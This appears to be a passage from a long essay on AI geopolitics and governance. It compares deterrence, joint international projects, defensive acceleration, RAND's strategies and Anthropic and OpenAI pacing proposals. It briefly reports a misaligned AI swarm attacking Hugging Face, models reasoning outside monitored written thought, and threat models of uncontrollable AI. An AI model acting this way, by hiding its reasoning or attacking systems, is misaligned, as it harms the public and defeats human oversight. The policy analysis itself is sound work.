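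Hendrycks and Khoja say that if the rival races anyway, other states could consider "sober next steps". They don't say what those would be, but war is an obvious possibility. In that case, MAIM would have provided warnings before the war but failed to prevent it.

### Hardening as the alternative

Mazarr wrote his RAND essay after Hendrycks and Khoja's September 2025 reply, so the reply does not respond to it. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. He also sees little sign that the US or China is planning around such a moment. If he is right, attacks on data centres would be a dangerous response to a problem that may never arise.

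His alternative, "Resilient Equilibrium", starts with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, stay close to the AI frontier, and hide, disperse and harden its data centres. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour a more resilient AI industry.

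Mazarr thinks hardening calms a rivalry, since a rival gains nothing from an attack that can't succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think a hidden, heavily protected race would cause panic. Mazarr's view makes sense if no country can pull far ahead. But if an intelligence recursion can produce a huge lead, a rival has a strong reason to strike before the hardening is complete.

A country could also build a huge lead through small steps. If automated research let it take those steps several times as fast as another country, the gap would keep growing even though no single step looked decisive. Mazarr's argument therefore depends on both countries progressing gradually and at similar speeds.

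### How likely it is, and for how long

After reading the reply, Delaney multiplied three guesses to estimate the chance that MAIM will arise, and got about 25%. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gave a 60% chance that it will use sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it does so, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. A commenter on his post arrived at about 60% for the milder kinds of sabotage but only 17% for the extreme kinds.

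Even the lower figure is too high for governments to ignore, and it would justify preparing ways to stop a cyberattack on a data centre from escalating into war. But it is a poor reason for a government to leave its own laboratories exposed in the hope that a rival will do the same.

Sabotage may also get harder with time. If algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, as the same commenter assumed, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size in an ordinary building. Hendrycks and Khoja want to use the years before then to set up inspections, but rivals would have to agree to them while their projects were still easy to find.

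## Steer by joint projects, defensive technology and open options

MAIM is meant to deter states from bidding for superintelligence. Other steering plans aim to make such a bid less threatening to rival states, either by making them part-owners of the project or by building up defences so that a rival's AI could do less damage. RAND doubts that anyone yet knows which danger will come first, and wants the United States to prepare for several futures at once.

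### A CERN for AI

The best-known model for a shared project is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states pay according to their national income, and each has one vote on its council. A "CERN for AI" would pool money, chips and researchers in the same way. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a strict version, the Multinational AGI Consortium, which would have a worldwide monopoly on building advanced AI.

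CERN's rules suit physics better than AGI. Its convention requires it to publish its results, but a laboratory that published the weights (the trained parameters) of a dangerous model would give the model to everyone. The weights would have to stay inside the laboratory, where the host country could seize them. Equal votes would also put off the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power but would have the same vote as Portugal.

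The United States never became a member state of CERN, but it helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider after Congress cancelled a bigger American collider in 1993, largely because of its cost. This suggests that a leading state will help pay for someone else's laboratory once it has decided not to build its own. American AI companies can still raise enormous sums, so the US government does not yet have that reason to help fund a joint AI laboratory.

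### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought, a research non-profit, offers another precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 under American leadership, owned a global network of communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they had invested. The American member began with about 61%, and its share fell as more countries joined and used the satellites. Forethought argues that a commercial consortium is a closer match than CERN or the Manhattan Project because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. It doesn't claim that the Intelsat model is clearly better than those two, or that governments should build AGI together.

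In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, the philosopher MacAskill (2026) bases a design on the precedent and describes the design as work in progress. A small group of democracies would found the project and pay for it by buying equity. Equity would determine votes, with 52% going to the United States, and every country with more than 1% of the investment would get a board seat. Members would ban frontier training outside the project.

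They would also share control of the compute and the weights. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests encrypting the weights and giving each founding member only some of the pieces, so that no member could copy the stored model alone. But somebody has to put the pieces together to run the model, so the country with the data centres might still be able to take it, unless the chips prevented this.

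MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on AGI. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he says this would give it room to slow down during an intelligence explosion, and that even pausing for a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. He also wants no single country to control superintelligence. These aims are hard to reconcile with an American majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States would win any decision that needed only a simple majority. If the most important decisions needed two-thirds, it would need the support of countries with about another 15% of the votes, which would give its allies real power as long as they stuck together.

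The monopoly is also incomplete without China. A ban agreed among democracies doesn't bind China, so the project could pause only for as long as its lead allowed, as in Aschenbrenner's plan. Intelsat faced a similar gap, because the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network. That did little harm to Intelsat because two satellite networks can exist side by side, but two superintelligence projects might not be able to.

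Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* lists other dangers of a joint project compared with well-regulated private companies, including bureaucracy, worse decisions and too much power in one place. MacAskill still thinks a good design is worth working out in advance, because political opinion could change suddenly and leaders might then set up a project in a hurry.

### Whether a leading state would join

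A joint project gives the leading country money and legitimacy, and can secure the cooperation of allies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Members would also have less reason to build frontier models of their own and release them openly. In return, the leading country gives up its chance of having superintelligence to itself.

Invented numbers can illustrate this choice. Suppose that a government values sole control of superintelligence at 100, thinks it has a 60% chance of getting there first, and thinks a race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. Racing is then worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 48. If the government would get 52% of the value of a joint project with a 5% risk of catastrophe, joining is worth 100 × 0.52 × 0.95, or about 49. But if it is 90% sure of winning the race, racing is worth 72, and it won't join. A joint project therefore appeals least to a government that is confident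 of its lead, and Trump's government talks as if it is confident.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory and finds a similar obstacle. The players gain most from cooperating, but if they play only once, they end up sabotaging each other. When Root adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI, cooperation to stop the technology spreading becomes possible. So evidence of shared danger might help a joint project more than a cleverer voting rule would.

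### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes leaving AGI to companies that are open to investors from all over the world and regulated by their host countries. If Chinese investors owned part of an American AGI company, China would profit from its success and have less reason to sabotage it. Bostrom compares his model with a CERN or an Intelsat for AI and says no structure can fully achieve every goal people have for AGI, such as safety, legitimacy, efficiency and fair sharing of the benefits.

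| | CERN model | Intelsat model, as MacAskill adapts it | Open global investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Member states, by national income | Member states, by buying equity | Private and public investors anywhere |
| Who votes | Each member equally | Members by equity, with 52% for the US | Shareholders, within the host country's laws |
| Who holds the weights | The laboratory | Founding members jointly | The company |
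| Why a leading state would join | It can't or won't pay for its own project | It shares the cost and keeps a majority | It keeps its companies and gains foreign capital |

Bostrom's model requires the least from the leading state, so it is the easiest of the three to start. Anthropic's planned stock-market listing is already a partial step towards it. But a share is only a legal claim, and its value depends on the host country honouring it. If superintelligence gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage, no court could force it to pay Chinese shareholders. Beijing would foresee this, so the shares would give it the least reassurance about a decisive American advantage, which is its main fear.

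Shareholders' influence may also be small. Technology companies often give their founders extra votes, and people in poor countries can't afford many shares. The model doesn't slow AI development, since more investment would pay for more chips. It would work best if AI makes many people rich without letting anyone dominate the world, but rivals would then have less need for reassurance.

### Defensive acceleration

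Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, answered Andreessen's manifesto within weeks with his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that technology has done enormous good, but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed, and that people should hurry to build technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He wants the protection to be decentralised, so that nobody has to trust a world government or a single company to provide it.

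A technology favours the defender if it makes an attack cost more than it does to resist. Clean indoor air is a good biological example. Filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light work against many airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified yet, whereas scientists can't finish a vaccine until they know the virus. If each infected person would infect R₀ others without protection, and protection prevents a share *f* of infections, the outbreak shrinks when

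R₀(1 − f) < 1, or f > 1 − 1/R₀

To stop an outbreak from growing, protection must prevent two-thirds of infections if the virus has an R₀ of 3, and 90% if it has an R₀ of 10. Clean air alone probably couldn't prevent 90%, since people also infect each other at close range. But even partial protection slows an outbreak and gives people time to make a vaccine. A building's owner pays for the filters, while much of the benefit goes to people who never enter it, so owners will install too few.

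In computer security, Buterin puts hope in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Defenders have to find every flaw because an attacker usually needs only one, and a proof can rule out whole classes of flaws. Proofs used to take experts so long that few companies bothered with them, but AI could make them much faster to write. Proofs don't help when the specification is wrong or an employee gives away a password.

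Offence may still move first. Suppose that defenders get a new AI model *h* days before attackers have anything as good. Attackers then need *a* days to make a working attack, and defenders need *p* days to find the flaw, repair it and install the repair everywhere. The defence is ready in time only if

p < h + a

AI shortens *a* and the parts of *p* spent finding and repairing flaws. It shortens installation less, because a hospital can't restart its machines whenever a new patch arrives. If installation takes 30 days and an attack takes one, defenders need a head start of at least 29 days, even if AI finds and repairs the flaw instantly. Someone has to provide that head start by holding back the model, and it would end if anyone published an equally capable open-weight model. This is awkward for Buterin, who distrusts central control and likes open source.

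Vitalik Buterin doesn't rely on defence alone. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested a way to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two if liability rules were not enough. Large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies authorised them every week. This would give defenders time, but it is also a moratorium with a very powerful off switch, the kind of measure d/acc was supposed to make unnecessary.

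A joint project could also provide the head start. One of MacAskill's reasons for a monopoly is that the project could speed up some uses of AI with less military value and ban especially dangerous ones. It could give vaccine makers or software maintainers access to a model before anyone else.

Defensive technology helps most against people who misuse AI. Secure software and clean air would close some routes to harm by a superintelligence that its developers couldn't control, but nobody could list every route. Defences can also frighten a rival. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, partly because each feared that the other might attack if it could block retaliation. Air filters don't have this problem, so they are a better place to start than missile interceptors.

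### RAND's seven strategies

Joint projects and defensive technology each suit some futures better than others, and RAND's work on strategy starts from this problem. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), vice president Jim Mitre warns that a Manhattan Project might spur China to race, while a moratorium might let China get ahead.

RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage on an Uncertain Path* (September 2026) sets out a full strategy on these lines. It argues that every pure strategy relies on unresolved assumptions and has its own "pathology". In *Import AI 473* (2026), Jack Clark describes the seven strategies RAND considers and the five uncertainties on which the choice depends. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject.

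1. Danger proximity is how soon AI becomes too dangerous to be worth its benefits. If the danger is close, the United States should buy time and build defences.
2. Coexistence feasibility is whether people and advanced AI can live together in a stable way. If they can't, the United States should restrain AI or find other ways to protect civilisation.
3. Restraint feasibility is whether people can cooperate to hold AI back without coercion.
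4. Decisive strategic advantage is whether any single actor can achieve one.
5. Suppression feasibility is whether technology controls can stop a domestic or foreign AI programme.

The last column below gives a rough idea of how each of the seven strategies could fail. It is inferred from these uncertainties and is not RAND's wording.

| Strategy | What the United States would do | How it could fail |
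|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lead AI development and suppress other programmes | Rivals keep up, or the winner can't control its AI |
| Co-Development | Build safe superintelligence with a consortium that includes China | A member cheats, or no superintelligence is safe |
| Preparedness | Use voluntary commitments, phased releases, independent evaluation and plans for recovery | The first major accident leaves nobody able to recover |
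| Moratorium | Seek a verifiable global halt above set thresholds | States refuse or cheat, or people needed the AI to escape another danger |
| Deterrence | Halt its own frontier work and prevent or destroy foreign programmes | A hidden foreign programme survives and takes the lead |
| Continuity of Society | Build scattered, self-sufficient settlements hardened against AI | The AI can reach the settlements |
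| Acceleration | Rely on markets, competition and quick correction of mistakes | A mistake is too large or too sudden to correct |

RAND groups Dominance, Co-Development and Preparedness under "coexistence", meaning people living with advanced AI, not countries living with one another. The group can therefore include a plan to suppress every rival. RAND's Deterrence strategy is stricter than MAIM because the United States would stop its own frontier development as well as threatening everyone else's.

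The five uncertainties would give 32 combinations even if each had only two possible answers. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses only three questions (whether AI is heading for superintelligence, how easily rivals can copy breakthroughs and whether China is really racing) and still produces eight possible worlds. No government can prepare a separate strategy for each, so it has to look for steps that help in many of them.

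### The Freedom of Action programme

RAND proposes that the United States spend money now to keep its options open. It calls this strategy Freedom of Action, and Clark describes four parts.

The United States would build what RAND calls a human-AI ecosystem by investing in AI safety, tools that keep people in charge and ways of sharing AI's benefits. It would also build a security architecture to monitor what frontier AI can do at home and abroad, track the compute behind it and verify any future agreement. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) had already called both prerequisites for benefiting from AI. It argued that the ecosystem depends on the security architecture, because nobody can build a stable ecosystem amid constant conflict.

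The other parts deal with institutions. The armed forces and intelligence agencies would adapt to AI. Citizens, companies and governments would get AI tools, emergency plans and better information. Much of this would be worthwhile even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that change will be slow.

RAND's programme aims to secure an American geopolitical advantage and to make sure that humanity survives with control over its future, and these aims can conflict. A president might one day have to choose between a riskier path that keeps the United States ahead and a safer one that doesn't. RAND's *The Strategist's Dilemma* (2026) addresses this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's distinction between reasons everyone has, such as preventing human extinction, and special duties, such as an American president's duty to Americans. The paper argues that catastrophic risk should limit which strategies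 a leader may consider, rather than be weighed against national advantage. This is a good rule, but a leader applying it still has to decide how much risk is too much.

### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy of April 2026 has a narrower aim: avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, above all a ruinous war with China. They don't try to win the race or slow it. In a September interview, they compared the transition to "shooting the rapids" on an unmapped river, where surviving is a large part of success and the government has only limited influence over the speed of the water.

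The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s the Americans and Soviets each feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons. By the late 1960s both had arsenals that could survive one, so leaders no longer had to act at once in a crisis. Frelinger and Mueller want to give leaders the same kind of time by making the AI industry more resilient and finding ways to counter an enemy's new AI weapons. This works if the danger comes from frightened governments, but it does much less if the danger is the AI itself, because waiting doesn't make a badly designed system safe.

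*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) offers six archetypes. Pascal's Chatbot Q&As' summary, *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the AI Era*, lists them as technological leadership, fast adoption at home, a central place in the world's AI networks, domestic safety, benefits for Americans and benefits for the world. ChatGPT wrote the summary, so it is only a rough guide. On this account, a government could pursue all six at once, for example by adopting AI quickly while also testing it for safety, whereas RAND's later seven include strategies that cannot be combined, such as Acceleration and a Moratorium.

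The two lists differ because they address different concerns. Mazarr and Agachi think AI's effects may take longer to appear than enthusiasts claim, and Mazarr told a RAND podcast that the competition is mainly social, not technological. They recommend "no-regret" steps, which would be useful however AI develops. The September strategy gives more weight to the possibility that a wrong choice ends in catastrophe.

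Other RAND authors make resilience the goal of policy, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) blames the wait-and-see approach to AI for failing to build resilience. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience is also a way to compete, because what counts in the long run is a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. If one country gains 100 and loses 40 while another gains 80 and loses 10, the second is ahead, 70 to 60. Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems will have accidents however carefully people run them. The argument is convincing only for accidents that a country survives, since resilience can't help after one that destroys it.

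### Whether hedging leaves the choice to the fastest company

The obvious objection to hedging is that companies go on building while a government keeps its options open, so the fastest company decides how superintelligence arrives. RAND's own model of the race gives this objection some support. It suggests that incentives will favour faster development until states find ways to coordinate, based on common knowledge of the risks. A government that does nothing about speed is therefore in effect choosing faster development. Clark thinks current American policy already resembles RAND's Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

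A crisis could also make leaders abandon a hedge. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants faced a national security emergency on the way to AGI. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. A real president with the same belief might well stop preparing for several futures and race to reach AGI first.

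The objection is strongest against wait-and-see. The July 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* warns against treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. The objection also has some force against AGI Rideout, which accepts that governments can't do much about the pace. If they can't, Frelinger and Mueller are being realistic. But Amodei and others now propose ways to change the pace, and a strategy that rules this out from the start gives up an option.

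Freedom of Action has a better answer, because it proposes funding things a government needs before it can slow AI down. A president who wanted to halt dangerous training tomorrow would have to know where it was happening and how to check that China had stopped too. IFP similarly thinks automated research warrants some preparation, even though it finds the risks poorly understood.

This answer works only if the preparations finish in time, so the money would have to come soon. If governments need 18 months to develop a way of verifying limits, and a company automates its research in 12, the option to agree on those limits beforehand will disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. An emergency plan also needs agreed triggers that are too specific for a president to explain away easily, or it will be as vulnerable to "salami slicing" as MAIM is.

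Preparing for one option can also rule out another. China can see American data centres and weapons programmes, but it can't see whether Washington intends to dominate or cooperate. If the United States builds everything it would need for Dominance, Beijing may refuse Co-Development and prepare for a race. The safest options to fund first are those China would also want the United States to have, such as tools for verifying an agreement and plans for containing an accident.

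## Slow: pace development so that safety work can keep up

RAND's Freedom of Action would prepare the United States to slow AI down but leave the decision for later. Supporters of pacing want to start slowing now. They would let companies keep training better models, as long as researchers had time to understand each one and show that its safeguards worked before moving to the next.

### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

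The March 2023 letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. It asked all laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No pause or moratorium followed. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, four months later. Amodei has since compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

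In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which gathered more than 1,300 signatures. Amodei took up the letter's phrase two months later. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* says the biggest question in the debate over pacing is whether to curb the use of AI to design better AI.

### What changed Amodei's mind

As recently as January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He expected authoritarian states to keep developing it if democracies slowed down.

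By September two developments had changed his mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and Hugging Face had been attacked. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

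His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order. The first is to embed evaluators in each frontier company. They would inspect the training process as well as finished models, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents. The other steps depend on this one, because a company has little reason to slow down if it can't check whether its rivals are keeping their promises.

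In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wants governments to help with this, but The Indian Express quotes him as saying that companies should set standards voluntarily in the meantime, because laws take time.

The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments. According to the Bulgarian newspaper *24 Chasa*, Amodei describes options that vary in ambition. Countries could ban clearly dangerous uses of AI, test models jointly before release, or limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. The hardest option is a broad slowdown or temporary halt, which he thinks is unlikely in the near future because countries could cheat and compliance would be difficult to check.

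### Five principles for a law

Amodei's second essay, published in November, outlines legislation based on part of the plan. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest summary of the essay's five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new frontier model before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it. They would also disclose serious incidents.
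2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would test models. Through a defined procedure, the authorities could block a model's release, its internal use or its training.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Companies would have to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation's capabilities. The regulator could extend the wait.
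5. **Pacing.** The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching safety and security.

The most important change from earlier safety policies is that these rules would apply during development. A dangerous model can do harm before anyone sells it, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He would also keep existing liability law, so a company that failed to take reasonable care would have to pay for the damage even if it had followed every AI rule. He therefore disagrees with those in the administration who favour preemption.

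### What the speed limit would restrict

The fourth principle is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company had not reached that point in June. During the waiting period, a company could still train new models, but its researchers would have to use older ones for capability work.

A simple model shows how much this would slow things down. Suppose that a company would need W days to build its next model with the old model's help, and that the new model makes research s times as fast. Without a waiting period the work takes W/s days. With a waiting period of w days, shorter than W, it takes w + (W − w)/s. The difference is

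delay = w(1 − 1/s)

If the new model speeds up research by 20%, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays its successor by only 10 to 15 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 30 to 45 days. As the speedup grows, the delay approaches the full length of the wait. The rule therefore slows development little while AI is a modest help, and matters most when runaway self-improvement is about to begin. The cycle in which each model helps build the next could repeat only four to six times a year.

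The rule would be hard to write because somebody has to decide when a model is "much more capable". A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Safety and capability research also overlap, since making a model follow instructions better makes it more useful too. Evaluators with access to a company's records could check which model did which job, but they would often have to rely on the researchers to say what the job was for.

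### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic is testing a weaker speed limit, a 14-day wait. By the same arithmetic, this would delay a successor by one week if the new model doubled the speed of research. The loop could still repeat 26 times a year. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* presents the gap between this wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of how much pressure investors put on the company. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

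The delay to pretraining is a bigger step. Anthropic moved the start from November to January and says it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Mynavi News reports that small-scale research continues, that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others are due to follow. According to Reuters, Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

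According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is the source for nearly all these figures, and many of the more than 18,000 fixes could be trivial.

### What the other companies accepted

Sam Altman agreed with Amodei in September that the industry should pace frontier development, and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment to embedded evaluators. He stressed in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that pacing did not mean stopping. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a step is safe, before any big reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good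 results.

Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this committed him to no particular policy. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also sided with Amodei, as did Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who welcomed "deliberate pacing". Mark Zuckerberg was the main exception. ETV Bharat reported in September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

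OpenAI has since developed a different plan. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. For a test text of N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, the usual measure is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ)

Here p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. L is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower value means better prediction. For OpenAI's models, L fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4 and below 0.8 by November. The typical probability they gave to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to over 45%.

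Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit that none of them will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring models. One milestone he suggests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), is an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. Reading this reasoning may be losing its value because advanced models may do more of their thinking without writing it down, as OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, explains in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

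Unlike a cap on compute, a limit based on perplexity accounts for gains from better algorithms, but it misses gains made after pretraining. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although almost three years separate them. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that time. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measures. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's scores, because the test text is the company's private code.

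The two companies disagree most about who should decide. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts Amodei's proposed law with OpenAI's proposed agreement between laboratories, which gives governments no specific role. OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Amodei did welcome the perplexity measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

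### Whether companies can restrain themselves

Anthropic held back a product for safety reasons as early as 2022. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* recounts how Amodei decided not to release the first version of Claude, partly to avoid setting off a race. About three months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

Not all of Anthropic's written safety promises have lasted. In 2023 the company introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards. It promised to define each safety level in detail before reaching the one below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without fully defining the next level. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did set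 capability thresholds for that level. In February 2026 it dropped a more important promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Seven months later its chief executive decided the danger was serious enough to slow down.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 to work on safety and security. Brockman says it also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. The company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the same month, after the model did worse than its predecessor in safety tests.

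Under ChinaTalk's test, the training pause counts as pacing but the cancelled release doesn't, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for research. The cancellation doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI for long, since its November perplexity graph included GPT-6.2 and an even better internal model.

Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, and METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Both companies had promised to moderate their pace, not to stop, but it is hard to tell from their results that they slowed down at all.

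Joe Benton, who left an Anthropic safety team in September, wrote in a post quoted in Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* that many safety researchers feel their companies are caught in a race. If a company stops, less scrupulous competitors take its place, and if it continues, it may help cause enormous harm. OpenAI makes a similar argument for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of its September pause, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

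So far, companies seem willing to accept delays of weeks, especially after an embarrassing incident. None has yet let a rival get far ahead for the sake of safety, and the year or two that Amodei hopes for would require that unless rivals slowed down too.

### How much the evaluators can see

METR is the first organisation to receive Anthropic's highest level of access. In October the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and use of internal systems, much as its own risk teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models remain off limits. The lack of access to architecture is a serious gap, because a model's architecture can affect whether people can follow its reasoning.

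Amodei wrote in his September essay that evaluators should publish their main findings without editorial control by the company. The final terms come close to that. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can redact narrow categories of information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, so METR seems to have gained something by negotiating.

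Other evaluators get much less. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism.

Six people may not be enough either. Anthropic compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security executive Jacob Krell says that large banks have whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows that outsiders with good access can learn a lot, but a team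 this small could easily miss a problem that nobody had pointed it to.

### The charge that it is too weak

Although thezvi supports most of the five principles, he doubts that they would force laboratories to change much. He can't see how to write a requirement for risk reports that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. The major laboratories already test their models before release, so requiring tests achieves little unless failing one has consequences.

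Amodei's proposal would let the authorities stop a model's training. How useful this power is depends on the standard a model must meet, which the proposal leaves for later. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous before blocking it, they would probably rarely block one. Requiring the company to prove that its model was safe would be much stricter.

thezvi's deeper complaint is that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes anyone can build superintelligence safely, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong. Amodei promises to stop if he ever comes to believe that it can't be done. A promise like that is hard to rely on without a stated test, particularly from a company that has already dropped a pledge to pause.

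Some politicians think no amount of slowing is enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Casar responded to the essay by saying that "laws are better" than blog posts. Amodei agrees with him on that narrow point. Common Dreams also grants that Amodei's proposal is more detailed and has more explicit limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

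### Self-interest and the share offering

The timing of the essays invites suspicion that they were a publicity stunt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when the first appeared, and the second came out eleven days after its stock-market debut on 19 November, which raised $81 billion. Its shares closed almost 16% higher on the day of the second essay, so investors evidently didn't expect the new restraint to ruin the company. The rise is poor evidence of a stunt, though, because Amodei also wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and Mynavi News reports that traders noticed this passage.

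Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further, claiming that the regulation Amodei wants would put people tied to Anthropic in charge of the whole industry. It points to the funding and personal relationships that link the company with AI safety organisations. These links are a good reason not to let companies pick their own auditors. They are a weaker objection to Amodei's proposal, in which the government would license the testers, and Congress could add rules on conflicts of interest. The charge also doesn't fit METR's behaviour very well, since METR's November report gave critics their best evidence that Anthropic was speeding up while calling for a slowdown.

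### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If the leading AI companies jointly promised to delay their next models, customers or prosecutors could argue that they were acting as a cartel. Știrile ProTV reports that Amodei wants the US government to consider exemptions so that companies can coordinate on safety.

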